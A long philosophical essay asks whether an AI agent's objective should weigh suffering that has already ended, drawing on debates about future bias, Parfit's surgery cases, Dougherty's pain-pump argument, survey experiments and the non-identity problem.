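# Past suffering in an artificial agent's utility function

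## The question and the concepts it needs

An artificial agent's objective is the rule it uses to rank the outcomes of its possible actions. Researchers have proposed some objectives for powerful AI systems that count the welfare of every being that ever lives, and others that count welfare only from the moment of choice onward, which leaves out suffering that has already ended. Suppose an AI system runs a relief budget for a poor district and can pay for either a clinic or wells, both for people alive now. A famine struck the same district a century ago, and everyone who lived through it has since died, so no spending can help them. The system's designer still has to decide whether its objective should count the famine.

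Three questions bear on that decision, and they are easy to run together:

- Was the suffering bad?
- Is it still bad that it happened?
- Does it give an agent a reason to act?

Few people would deny that the famine was bad for the people who starved. It is less obvious whether it is still bad that they starved, because nobody is hungry from that famine today. In *History and Persons*, the philosopher Kahane holds that it is still bad. On this view, pain stays just as bad as time passes, and only the way it matters changes. People ought to know and care about past suffering, but since nobody can undo it, it cannot matter as something to prevent, the way future suffering does. Kahane allows that some past crimes are relevant to what people do now, for instance through reparations, but adds that most past evil is not.

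His account of regret explains how something can remain bad without giving anyone something to do about it. To regret a tragedy is to prefer that things had gone otherwise, and a person can have that preference even though nothing will ever satisfy it. An AI system's objective can likewise rank a history without the famine above the actual one. This ranking may never affect a decision, because neither the clinic nor the wells can undo the famine.

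An agent can use the past as information even if its utility function gives no weight to past suffering. For example, it may study records of a past famine closely because they help it forecast the next one.

### Utility, expected value and welfare

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent prefers options with higher expected numbers. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015), which argues for instructing AI systems with utility functions, sets out the conditions under which such a function can represent an agent's preferences. The preferences must be complete (of any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). When results are uncertain, the agent chooses among lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and its preferences must meet two more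 conditions. Continuity requires that for any lottery ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is equally good. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into two options never reverses the preference between them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function.

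The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Hibbard's example, an AI police officer watches a hitman aim at a victim. Hibbard gives the nine possible outcomes values from 0 (both dead) to 1 (neither shot) and estimates how likely each is if the AI shoots and if it holds fire. Shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire has 0.36, so the AI shoots.

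The theorem does not limit what an outcome can be. An outcome could be the state of a street in the next minute or the entire course of the world.

Utility also differs from welfare, which is how well or badly a being's life or experience goes for that being. Suffering is negative welfare. Hibbard imagines a corporate server instructed to maximise profits; its utility function measures dollars, not anyone's welfare. The past matters here only for agents whose utility function takes welfare as an input, as it does under welfarism, the view that something is good or bad only if it is good or bad for somebody. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, distinguishes two versions of welfarism, because welfare can mean how well off someone is at a particular time or how good their life as a whole is for them. An hour of hunger falls either before or after the moment of choice, while the life of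 a seventy-year-old woman who went hungry as a child extends across it.

Welfare may also depend on more than experience. On a preference view, a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are satisfied, and some preferences can be satisfied after the person dies. Someone who died in the famine may have wanted her village to survive. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Ronnow-Rasmussen asks what a utilitarian should do with past preferences about the present or the future. If such preferences count, present and future events can still affect how well a dead person's life went.

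### Whole-history and forward-looking functions

A whole-history utility function assigns a number to the entire course of the world, including the past. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, defines one for cellular automata, which are model worlds made of cells whose states change by a fixed rule at each time step. A history is the complete sequence of these states. The function adds up the welfare of every structure that exists at any time step, so a structure that dissolved long ago still counts toward the total. Welfare depends on preferences over whole histories, so events after a structure dissolves can still raise or lower the welfare counted for it.

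For experienced welfare the whole-history function has a much simpler form:

U = P + F

Here P, the past term, is the welfare already experienced when the agent chooses, and F is the welfare still to come. P includes past joys as well as past pains, so it need not be negative. The famine belongs to P, and the clinic and the wells affect F.

This sum reflects what Kahane calls an impersonal standpoint, on which only the amount of value in a course of history matters. A person-centred standpoint is based instead on harms and benefits to the people who actually existed. The two can lead to different conclusions about whether a different past would have been better, because large changes in history change who exists afterwards. Kahane writes that if someone had prevented the Black Death, almost nobody born after 1353 would have existed.

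A forward-looking function, U = F in the notation above, scores only what happens from the moment of choice onward. In Hibbard's general agent, the value of the history so far is the utility of the present step plus the discounted value of the best continuation. This sum excludes the utility of earlier steps, but the utility function still takes the record of those steps as an input, so a designer could let past events affect how good the present step is. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward signals, also has the agent choose by predicted reward. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, likens reinforcement learning to act utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best consequences, because both select a present action by the good it will yield later. Both look forward, but a reward signal is whatever the designer makes it and need not track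 anyone's welfare.

As time passes, parts of F become parts of P, so a forward-looking agent evaluates a different F each day. This can threaten dynamic consistency, the property that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out.

Oesterheld considers applying a structure's utility function only to history from the time the structure begins to exist, but objects that this neglects how the past can depend on a present act. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box based on its forecast of the agent's choice. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about whether this kind of dependence should influence a choice. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about, while evidential decision theory judges it by how good the world would probably be, given that the agent does it.

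### Weighing the past and discounting the future

A time-neutral function gives equal welfare equal weight whenever it occurs. The idea comes from the theory of prudence. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* recounts that John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, agrees with the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick that rationality requires impartial concern for all parts of one's life, and that when an event happens is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. Their claim concerns a single life. An objective that adds the pains of the famine's victims to those of people now alive extends the claim across lives, and that extension needs its own defence.

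Future bias is the preference, other things equal, that pains be past and pleasures be future. In its extreme form, which *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* calls absolute future bias, past events count for nothing. A weight k on the past term puts the possibilities on one scale:

U = kP + F

With k = 1 and no discounting of F, the function is time-neutral. With k between 0 and 1, past pain counts for less than future pain. With k = 0, past pain has no weight and the function is forward-looking. A designer may choose k = 0 only because the past seems irrelevant to any decision, without believing that past pain matters less. The function is still future-biased, since it ranks a world where the pain was yesterday above one where the same pain comes tomorrow. Whether future bias is rational is disputed, and the case of a patient unsure whether an operation is over clearly illustrates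 the dispute.

The weight k is independent of how much the agent discounts the future. Discounting multiplies welfare n steps ahead by γ to the power n, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a pain ten steps ahead weighs about 35% as much as the same pain now. An agent with k = 0 and no discounting ignores a famine a century ago and gives full weight to one a century ahead. An agent with k = 1 and γ = 0.9 per year gives full weight to the past famine and almost none to the future one.

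The usual reasons for discounting the future do not apply to the past either. Hibbard introduces the discount factor through interest, since a dollar now will be worth more than a dollar in a year, and notes that it also keeps an infinite sum of future utilities from diverging. Oesterheld does not discount and accepts that his sum can diverge. Past welfare earns no interest, and its sum over a finite period does not diverge. The survey *Bias Towards the Future* also notes that agents can obviously trade the near future against the distant future, but that it is far from obvious that they can trade the future against the past. Changing k may therefore never redirect the relief budget, whereas changing γ easily can.

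A utility function is additive if it sums welfare, so that each amount contributes the same whatever the rest of the sum. P + F is additive, but average welfare over everyone who ever lives is not, because the effect of one more moderately happy life depends on how well all the others went. A ranking of options is separable from the past if it stays the same whatever past welfare was.

### Which systems the question concerns

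Developers train today's language models on large amounts of text and then shape their behaviour further, without building them around an explicit welfare function. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the company's intentions for its Claude models, generally favours good judgment and sound values over clear rules and decision procedures. It has the models weigh their priorities holistically, with a few hard constraints. Anthropic grants that a model may not always behave as the document intends, but even the intended behaviour is very different from maximising a sum like P + F.

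A trained model could still end up with something like a utility function that nobody wrote. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim in *Utility Engineering* that this has happened. They had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and fitted utilities to the answers. Larger models were more consistent, and in the largest, the probability of a preference cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1%.

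Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested a subset of the same statements more strictly. They turned each statement into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most attractive, and compared each version with fixed rival statements. A coherent chooser should never pick a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one against the same rival. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met that standard in 41.3% of full-ladder comparisons with reasoning off and 58.6% with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is severe, because one small dip makes the whole ladder count as a failure. Still, low rates of preference cycles on a fixed list look like weak evidence that a model has a stable ranking even of short statements, let alone of whole histories.

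The question of a past term applies most directly to proposed designs, such as Hibbard's and Oesterheld's, in which someone writes down the objective. It also applies to narrower systems that allocate housing, treatment or aid by an explicit score and, more speculatively, to whatever values a trained system may come to act on.

In the relief case the famine is the same whether the money goes to the clinic or the wells, so P cancels from the comparison. A past term could change a choice in four ways:

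1. The function is not additive, so the value of extra welfare now depends on how much there was before.
2. Living individuals carry their pasts with them, and what they went through affects what they should get.
3. The choice is evidence about the past, so one option makes it likelier that less suffering occurred.
4. The past can somehow be acted on, and P is not fixed after all.

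## A patient who does not know whether the pain is over

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a patient who needs surgery that is completely safe but very painful. He can't have an anaesthetic because the surgeon needs his cooperation, and afterwards a drug removes his memory of the last few hours. The patient wakes in hospital and asks a nurse whether the operation is over. She knows that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, but she can't remember which. Parfit is sure that, while she went to check, he would hope to be the patient who had already suffered for ten hours. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, counts the case among the most celebrated motivations for future bias.

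Little except the timing and the amount of pain can explain this hope. The surgery always succeeds, so the patient's health does not depend on the answer, and he cannot be distressed by memories of the ten hours because he has none. Yet he is hoping for nine more hours of agony over the course of his life. If each hour of pain counts as −1 in the function U = kP + F, then U = −10k if the operation is over and U = −1 if it is still to come. The patient therefore prefers the past operation only if k is below 0.1. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* quotes Parfit as writing, "I do in fact regard my past suffering with complete indifference," which would make his own k zero. The operations case by itself supports only a k below 0.1.

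A simpler case from Hare (2013), in *Time*, holds the amount of pain fixed. Someone wakes with an aching jaw, knowing that a dentist was to take out their wisdom teeth on Thursday, but unsure whether it is Thursday morning or Friday morning. Hare expects them to hope it is Friday. The course of the world, including Thursday's operation, is the same in both possibilities, so a whole-history function gives them the same number and cannot represent the hope. A forward-looking function can, because by Friday it no longer counts the operation.

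Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, uses a shorter version of Parfit's case to show how the preference shifts. The patient will have either a four-hour operation on Tuesday or a two-hour operation on Thursday. On Monday, when both are still ahead, he prefers the two-hour operation. On Wednesday, unable to remember Tuesday, he prefers the four-hour one. His preferences are dynamically inconsistent, but this looks harmless because on Wednesday he cannot change which operation he gets.

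Parfit used such cases against the self-interest theory, which says that each person should aim at whatever makes their own life go best as a whole. On this theory, the patient ought to hope for the one-hour operation. Philosophers disagree about Parfit's own verdict. Dougherty reads him as calling the patient's actual hope rationally permissible, while *Why are people so darn past biased?* describes him as neutral.

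The case leaves open whether ten hours of agony become less bad once they are over. The patient can agree that a life with ten hours of agony goes worse, in that respect, than a life with one, and still hope that he has already had the ten hours. A designer who uses the patient's relief to set k assumes that relief measures how bad a pain is, but it may only measure how much a person still has to dread.

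### Relief as a defence

The phrase for this attitude comes from the logician Arthur Prior's 1959 article "Thank Goodness That's Over". Prior argued that someone who says this when a pain ends is not thanking goodness that the pain ended on a certain date, or that its end coincides with their remark. "Why should anyone thank goodness for that?" he asked. He was criticizing a theory about the meaning of tensed language and, as Hare points out, was not arguing about future bias. Still, later defenders of the bias hold that an account of rational concern has to respect this kind of relief. Christopher Heathwood, whom Greene quotes, finds it completely reasonable for a person to stop caring about a past pain altogether: "Why should he care about it now? No reason—it's over and done with."

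Most defenders claim only that future bias is permissible. Antti Kauppinen adds that it should not worry us, because a preference about the past cannot influence what anyone does.

It is surprisingly hard to find an argument that would move someone who lacked the bias. Hare goes through several candidates and rejects them:

- People know more about the past than about the future. But it is unclear why anyone should want a pain to be the kind of event they can know more about.
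- People can often control the future and almost never the past. But this gives no reason to want a pain to lie beyond control, and the bias survives in cases where the future pain is just as unavoidable as the past one.
- Evolution may have favoured creatures that ignored past pains, because this kept their attention on things they could change. But people can attend to what they can change without being biased, and the bias has costs. Parfit observed that in old age, with little left to look forward to, a person may be better off without it.

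Hare concludes that he could not persuade an otherwise rational alien without future bias to adopt it. He does not think this refutes future bias, because he also could not convince an alien indifferent to the intensity of pain that intense pain is worse, and nobody finds that troubling. Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias*, likewise finds common-sense attitudes to time surprisingly difficult to justify. The lack of an argument is a problem for those who say that people *ought* to be future-biased, but those who say that people *may* be future-biased need only show that the arguments against it fail.

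### The charge of arbitrariness

Critics of future bias usually start from the bias towards the near, the preference for having good things soon and bad things later. Parfit (1984), in a paper for the Aristotelian Society, reports that the philosopher C. I. Lewis thought this bias too clearly irrational to be worth discussing. The critics argue that if being nearer in time is no reason to care more about a pain, then being in the future is no reason either. Meghan Sullivan is among the leading critics, and "Against Time Bias" (2015), her paper with Preston Greene, argues against both biases.

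The parallel between near bias and future bias is weak in one respect. Greene himself thinks the strongest objection to near bias is practical. A child who waits gets two marshmallows instead of one, so the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the reward. No such exchange is possible with the past. For the objection to future bias to be as strong, someone has to show that future bias also makes lives go worse.

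Hare also objects that only people who already reject future bias will accept the premise that pastness is no reason to care less. But he offers a comparison that makes the premise more tempting. A soldier on a parade ground knows that someone in the row has toothache, and wants to be standing south of the pain. That desire would be bizarre, and perhaps wanting to be later than a pain is no better. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how much time resembles space.

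*Bias Towards the Future* sets out a separate group of arguments based on the pattern of people's preferences. Philosophers have claimed that people want their own pains to be in the past but do not care whether a stranger's pain is past or future, and that they have this bias about experiences but not about other goods and bads, such as having a paper published. Neither difference seems relevant to whether a pain should count for less once it is over. Greene and Sullivan add that people probably judge more dispassionately about others, so if one of the two attitudes is mistaken, it is more likely the one about themselves. These arguments depend on what people actually prefer, and the experiments below cast doubt on them.

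Hare's own attitudes to his daughter's pain produce an outright contradiction. She was to have either a more painful dental operation on Wednesday or a less painful one on Thursday. When he imagines sitting at her bedside on Thursday morning, he hopes that the worse operation is already over. When he imagines her far away and out of contact, he hopes that she is getting the milder one. Now suppose he does not know whether she is near or far. If she is far away, his wife is with her. He is better at calming people before an operation, and his wife is better at comforting them afterwards. This gives four possibilities:

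| | Worse operation, already over | Milder operation, still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter is near | A | C |
| Daughter is far | B | D |

He prefers B to A, because his wife would be there to comfort her, and C to D, because he would be there to calm her. At the bedside he prefers A to C, and at a distance he prefers D to B. No utility function can reproduce these preferences, because they form a cycle in which he prefers B to A, A to C, C to D and D to B. Hare concludes only that he must stop being selective, since being biased about her pain in every case would also remove the cycle. A designer who wanted an agent to disregard the past pains of the person in front of it, while counting everyone else's, would have to give up one of the four preferences.

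### Dougherty's two pills

Kauppinen's claim that future bias cannot influence action looks doubtful. Christian Tarsney describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which it does, and Dougherty gives a case that needs no predictor. Dougherty's case combines future bias with risk aversion, which here means being willing to accept a slightly worse expected result to narrow the gap between the good and bad outcomes. People who buy fire insurance appear to do this, since they know the insurer expects to profit.

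On Monday a patient learns that he faces one of two equally likely courses of surgery. The early course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday. The late course involves three hours of pain on Thursday. After any operation he has amnesia for several days, so on Wednesday he will not know which course he is on.

On Monday he can take a pill called Help Early, which takes 29 minutes off Thursday's pain if he is on the early course and adds 31 minutes if he is on the late one. On Wednesday he can take Help Late, which adds 30 minutes on the early course and removes 30 minutes on the late one. In minutes of pain:

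| | Tuesday | Thursday, no pills | Thursday, Help Early only | Thursday, both pills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early course | 240 | 60 | 31 | 61 |
| Late course | 0 | 180 | 211 | 181 |

On Monday all the pain lies ahead, so the possible totals without pills are 300 and 180 minutes. Help Early changes them to 271 and 211. A risk-averse patient takes it because it halves the gap between them, from 120 minutes to 60, while raising the expected pain by only one minute, from 240 to 241.

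By Wednesday, a patient who ignores past pain considers only Thursday, when he faces either 31 or 211 minutes of pain. The late course, which was the good outcome on Monday, is now the bad one. Help Late changes the figures to 61 and 181, which narrows the gap without increasing his expected pain, so he takes that too. Without any pills, he would have suffered for 60 or 180 minutes. The pills add a minute of pain whichever course he is on, and Dougherty calls such a person a pain pump.

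A time-neutral patient with the same dislike of risk takes only Help Early. On Wednesday he still counts Tuesday's pain, so Help Late would widen his gap from 60 minutes to 120. The pump also works on a patient whose bias is only partial. If he gives Tuesday's pain a weight of k, Help Late narrows his gap for any k below 0.625. A biased patient accepts Help Early even if he knows on Monday that he will take Help Late on Wednesday, because accepting narrows his possible totals from 330 or 150 minutes to 301 or 181.

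Dougherty thinks future bias is more likely to be at fault, because risk aversion seems so reasonable. Greene, who also rejects future bias, is not convinced. People are usually said to insure money because each extra dollar does them less good than the last, so losing twice as much is more than twice as bad. But two units of experienced pain are just twice as bad as one. Someone who is risk-averse about the pain itself needs a different justification, and Greene mentions Lara Buchak's work as one attempt to supply it.

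This objection matters a good deal for artificial agents. An agent that maximises the expected value of kP + F is not risk-averse about minutes of pain. It refuses Help Early because the pill raises the expected total, and it has no reason to want Help Late when k = 0. Ignoring the past therefore does not expose it to a pain pump. An agent can be exposed, however, if its designer makes long suffering count more than proportionally. For example, an agent that minimises the expected square of the total minutes, ignoring past minutes, takes both pills.

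Hare replies differently, comparing the patient with Eve in a puzzle about Satan's apple. Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices, one at a time, and expels her from Eden if she eats infinitely many. Each slice is worth eating whatever she does about the others, so she eats them all and loses Eden. Nobody concludes that she was irrational to prefer Eden or to like apple. Hare suggests that people deserve rational criticism for not following a plan only if, at some moment, deciding on the plan would have made them follow it. Eve had no such moment, and neither did the patient, whose choice on Monday cannot control his choice on Wednesday. Hare admits that this also excuses people whose cyclical preferences let a trader drain them of money. The excuse would be weak for an artificial agent whose designer could have let it commit itself on Monday.

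*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* (Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller 2023) accepts that it is irrational to be both risk-averse and future-biased, but denies that either preference has to be irrational alone. Similarly, a person may prefer mince to watermelon, watermelon to cake, or cake to mince, but it is irrational to hold all three preferences at once. It would be sensible to avoid combining risk aversion with future bias, but according to Caruso, Latham and Miller, in *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, research by Braddon-Mitchell and his co-authors found that about 25% of people have both, and that these people do make series of choices that leave them worse off.

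### The argument from regret

Greene and Sullivan reach a practical result without relying on risk aversion. They use "regret" to mean preferring that one had chosen differently. Greene defends a modest rule that it is irrational for people to choose an option they are certain they will regret over one they are certain they will never regret. He restricts the rule to people who already have all the relevant information and have no other reason to criticise their future preferences.

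Suppose Jack wins a dinner at a fine restaurant and can book it for any night this week. All nights are equally convenient and he is not impatient. If he books Monday, then on Tuesday he will wish the dinner were still to come and regret his choice. The same is true of every night except the last, so the rule tells him to book the last night. If there is no deadline, he keeps postponing, and if he lives forever, he may never eat.

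The rule gives worse results for someone who gives past pleasures no weight. Suppose Billy can have two cookies now or one later. If he takes the two, he will regret it once he has eaten them, because he would then rather have the one still to come. If he waits, Greene argues, he will never regret it, because after both times have passed he does not care which he had. Under the rule, Billy therefore waits for one cookie instead of taking two, and by the same reasoning he would wait for a crumb instead of taking ten cookies. If he gave past pleasures half weight, he would still regret taking three cookies now over two later, since three past cookies would count as one and a half.

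A defender might let the weight of an experience fade after it ends. Greene grants that this avoids the bad trades, although Jack still has to book the last night. But it also makes the hospital patient's preference depend on how long ago the longer operation ended, which is strange because Parfit's patient does not need to know this. In Greene's illustration, the patient would hope for the shorter future operation if the longer one ended four hours ago, and for the longer past operation if it ended six hours ago.

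The rule about regret may not deserve the trust Greene places in it. It works well for a drinker who knows that she will want a second beer at dinner and wish afterwards that she had read her book. She can learn from her regret that the second beer was a bad idea. Jack learns nothing from his regret on Tuesday about Monday's dinner that he did not know when he booked it, so a defender of future bias can reasonably tell him to ignore the regret. Greene and Sullivan concede that adults do not usually have such regrets, though they add that this does not make the bias rational. An artificial agent would have them only if someone built them in. An agent that simply maximises F when it chooses will take two future cookies over one.

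### What people prefer when researchers ask

Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) asked people how much someone should earn for dull data-entry work. Participants asked for more money when they imagined doing the work in the future than when they imagined having already done it. The difference disappeared when participants saw both versions side by side, which suggests that they did not think it was justified. When a stranger did the work, its timing made no difference. Other experiments in the study did find an effect of timing for other people. Participants awarded an accident victim 42% more when her suffering lay ahead than when it was over, and they gave a friend a bottle of wine that cost 37% more when they were going to use the friend's holiday home than when they had already used it.

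In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty (2015) builds a further argument on answers like these. He holds that a rational person trades an experience against other goods, such as money, at the same rate whether the experience is past or future. People who ask for more before the work than after it break this rule, even if they are not risk-averse.

The effect may not be very robust, though. Caruso and colleagues reran a modified version, in which participants named fair pay for five hours of data entry that they, a friend or a stranger had done a month ago or would do in a month. Some participants first pictured the work in detail, while a control group did sums. The analysis covered 856 people in the United States, although the exclusions reported in the paper would leave 834. They found no overall difference between past and future pay. People in the control group who priced their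 own work named slightly higher pay, on average, for past work.

Pay is an indirect measure of preferences, but other studies ask about them directly. *Bias Towards the Future* describes experiments by Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton in which the person in the story temporarily cannot remember whether an event has happened. Most participants preferred ten unpleasant events in the past to one in the future, which is consistent with Parfit's guess about the operations. Most also preferred ten pleasant events in the past to one in the future. *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?*, a follow-up by Greene, Latham and colleagues, reports that most people would rather have one pleasant event in the future than two in the past. If these majorities all weighted past events by a factor k relative to future ones, k would be below 0.1 for pains and between 0.1 and 0.5 for pleasures, so no single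 k fits both.

*Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future* (Lee, Hoerl and colleagues, 2020) reports a different result from children and adults. Participants were asked whether they would rather be someone with an experience behind them or someone with the same kind of experience ahead. When the amounts were equal, they preferred pain in the past and pleasure in the future. When there was more pain or pleasure in the past, most of the children and about half of the adults gave up this preference. For those people, the bias only decided between equal amounts, so it could not lead them to make Dougherty's trades.

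The wording may explain the gap. Choosing whom to be invites people to compare whole lives, and most will pick the one with less pain. Memory may also explain it, because Lee's stories did not rule out that the person remembered the event, and a painful memory is itself a future pain. If so, the experiments whose characters forget the pain are a better test, and they suggest a bias strong enough to affect choices. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Wheeler also found that people were willing to accept additional past pain to avoid future pain.

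Judgments about other people have mostly gone against the philosophers' predictions. In experiments by Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton, most participants wanted a third person's favourite meal to be in the future and their least favourite meal to be in the past, though this bias was somewhat weaker than for the participants' own meals. The same researchers tested good and bad events that are not experiences, and fewer than a quarter of participants were time-neutral about them. The results may differ from those of the 2008 pay study because these third persons had names, jobs and tastes, which made it easier to take their point of view.

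Caruso and colleagues tested that explanation on 834 people, again in the United States, with a story close to Parfit's. An implanted device releases a drug that causes one day of pain or one day of pleasure, and the person wakes up unable to remember whether this has happened. Participants could prefer that it happened two days ago, prefer that it would happen in two days, or have no preference. Among the control participants who imagined their own pain, 51.5% wanted it in the past, 24.2% wanted it in the future and 24.2% had no preference. For a stranger's pain, 37.8% wanted it in the past and 39.2% had no preference. The explanation predicted that asking people to picture the scene in detail would increase the bias, but it did not reliably do so. The separate groups were small (the 51.5% comes from 66 people), and no difference between particular groups remained significant after correction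 for the number of comparisons. Still, 51.5% is much lower than philosophers have tended to assume for a case like this.

Some researchers suspect that people discount the past because they cannot change it. *Future bias in action* (Latham, Miller, Norton and Tarsney 2021) tested this with situations in which people can causally affect the past. *Bias Towards the Future* reports that future bias weakened in these situations but did not disappear. Participants more inclined to think of themselves as placing events in the past or the future were also less biased. So people's inability to change the past seems to be part of the explanation.

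### From survey answers to an objective

If a designer wants an agent to share typical human attitudes to past pain, giving all past experiences a single weight would probably misrepresent people, who in these studies seem to discount past pains more heavily than past pleasures. The answers also depend on the question. An objective based on which experiences people want to have would give past pain little weight, while one based on whom they would rather be would give it more. More participants would make either answer more precise, but the designer would still have to choose between the questions.

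Surveys can also record what people think they *should* prefer. Caruso and colleagues cite a study by Latham, Miller, Norton and Tarsney in which the share of people who were future-biased did not differ significantly from the share who thought one should be. This suggests that people endorse the bias and do not merely suffer from it. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because a habit of ignoring what cannot be changed could produce both the preference and the approval of it. Tracing the bias to such a habit would remove one reason for trusting the intuition, but it would not prove that past pain deserves full weight.

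An agent whose job is to satisfy people's preferences still faces the issue, even though it needs no view of its own about past pain, because Dougherty's patient does not have one stable preference to satisfy. On Monday, after taking Help Early, he would rather not take Help Late, and on Wednesday he asks for it. He is sincere on both days. An AI system in charge of the hospital's medicines could follow his current preference and give him the pill, or follow his Monday preference and withhold it.

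## Another person's suffering, long finished

The hospital patient is relieved about his own pain. An AI system that runs a relief budget considers only other people's pain, and people often see past pain differently when it is not theirs. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that he is an exile who has left his widowed mother behind and rarely hears from her. It would trouble him little to learn that he had suffered terribly last year, but it would trouble him greatly to learn that his mother, now dead, had suffered terribly in the year before she died.

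He can do nothing about either year, so his powerlessness cannot explain why only one of them troubles him. The case is good evidence that people care about some finished suffering for its own sake, but it does not show that they care about it as much as they would if it still lay ahead. In the function U = kP + F, his distress means that k must be above zero for his mother's pain. It would have to be 1 only if he would be no more troubled to learn that the same ordeal was still to come. Her death also complicates the comparison, because after learning about his own bad year he can still turn to the years he has left, which he cannot do on her behalf.

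The daughter in Hare's dental cases does have a future, and Hare was future-biased about her pain only when she was near. Futility Closet's *The Nearby Daughter* (2021) quotes him as finding that a large majority of the people he asks share this pattern and feel that a parent who disagreed would be making a kind of mistake. This evidence is informal, and the experiments on strangers' pain gave less clear-cut results.

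Hare suggests that whether he has the bias depends on how near his daughter is, how vividly he is aware of her present condition, and when he will next talk to her. If he is at her bedside, he will soon be talking to someone who hopes she has already had the worse operation. If she is at a remote monastery without a telephone, he will not talk to her for two months, and by then they will both wish she had had the milder one.

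None of these affects how bad the pain is. A hospital's AI system that copied Hare's pattern would disregard yesterday's pain in a ward it watched on live video and count it in a ward it knew only from written records. To avoid Hare's cycle, the system needs a single policy for both wards, but the designer cannot choose that policy on grounds of consistency alone.

### An agent with no pains of its own

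Sung's *Time Bias and Altruism* follows Hare in arguing that people's attitudes to the timing of others' pain should match their attitudes to the timing of their own. An AI system that cannot suffer has no attitudes about its own pain to extend to others. It could adopt those of the people it serves, which makes some sense for a living patient, because she would rather have the pain behind her and an agent acting for her could want the same. But the famine's victims dreaded the next day's hunger while they were alive, and now that they are dead, they have no point of view from which that hunger is safely over. Adopting people's biases therefore gives the agent no reason to discount the suffering of the dead.

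Some feature of past pain itself might be a reason to care about it. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) says that by far the best objection to caring less about remote pains is that a pain is no less painful for being further away in time. He points out that self-interested people cannot use this objection, because they care less about other people's pains even though those are no less painful for being someone else's. An impartial agent can use it, because it already gives a stranger's pain full weight. Parfit was discussing pains in the near and distant future, but the objection applies equally well to the past, since the famine hurt as much as it would have if it had happened this year.

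For the agent, "past" also means only that the suffering came before its moment of choice. If the designer had switched the same system on a year before the famine, a forward-looking utility function would have given the famine full weight, though the victims' hunger would have been the same. A person who is glad his pain is over at least has a stake in his own position in time, but for an impartial agent the switch-on date seems a poor reason to discount anyone's suffering.

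Being unable to change the past is no more a reason to discount another person's past suffering than it was to discount one's own. A relief system may learn that a village cut off by snow will go hungry this winter and that nobody can reach it. If the system ignored the past famine because it could do nothing about it, it would have to regard the village's hunger as unimportant too. It could leave both out of its calculations to save effort, but that wouldn't show that either matters less.

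### Wishing that history had gone better

Kahane holds that past suffering stays as bad as ever, and that the point of regret is to respond to the value in the past. In his view, someone who gave up all wishes about the past would be indifferent to its horrors. Kahane believes he almost certainly would not exist if the Holocaust had not happened, but still thinks he should wish it hadn't.

Kahane asks people to know about past suffering and to care about it. Adding a past term to an AI system's objective would not by itself achieve this. The system could compare the clinic and the wells without opening the famine records. The past term only gives it a ranking of histories, and that ranking is controversial.

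The controversy comes from the non-identity problem, which philosophers usually discuss in relation to the future. Many acts change who will later exist, so it makes no sense to ask whether they make things better for those later people. Kahane applies the problem to the past. Who exists depends on which couples meet and exactly when they conceive, and a war or an epidemic changes both. Without the Black Death there would have been no Holocaust, but the victims of the Holocaust would never have existed, so they would not have lived long and peaceful lives instead.

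Someone who takes the impersonal standpoint, on which only the amount of value in a history matters, should welcome this. A history without the Black Death could realistically have avoided the Holocaust too and been better overall. The same reasoning applies to earlier disasters, prehistoric massacres and millions of years of animal suffering. Kahane concludes that the impersonal standpoint leads to wishing that some gentler intelligent species had evolved instead of humanity. He compares this to using a guillotine to stop a headache, and objects that people regret the Holocaust for the sake of its victims, for whom a history without them is no better.

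The alternative is his person-centred standpoint, which is concerned with how things could have gone better for the people who actually lived. He illustrates the difference with three histories:

| History | Who lives in it | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | The actual people | 1 |
| The tragedy is averted | The same people | 7 |
| An earlier change replaces them | Different people | 12 |

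From the person-centred standpoint, we should wish for the second history. A function that adds up all welfare scores the three histories 1, 7 and 12, and so ranks the third highest. This matches the impersonal standpoint, because the function records how much welfare there is and not whose it is. A designer who adds P to an objective because the famine's victims deserve to count may be surprised that the objective gives the highest score to a history with other people in their place.

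The impersonal ranking has a second awkward result. Kahane points out that it can rank the actual history below one with a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living, as long as total wellbeing is higher. This holds even if the people who actually lived would have suffered more in that history.

A person-centred objective is harder to write than it looks. The obvious version adds up welfare only for people who actually live at some time. Most people alive today owe their existence to the Second World War, and most of their lives are worth living, so maximising this sum probably means keeping the war. Kahane finds that conclusion deeply wrong. He would give much more weight to sparing history's worst victims than to preserving the good lives that came later. He also adds an impersonal limit, because without one a slight benefit to actual people could justify wishing great misery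 on people who never existed. He admits this is only a gesture towards a full theory.

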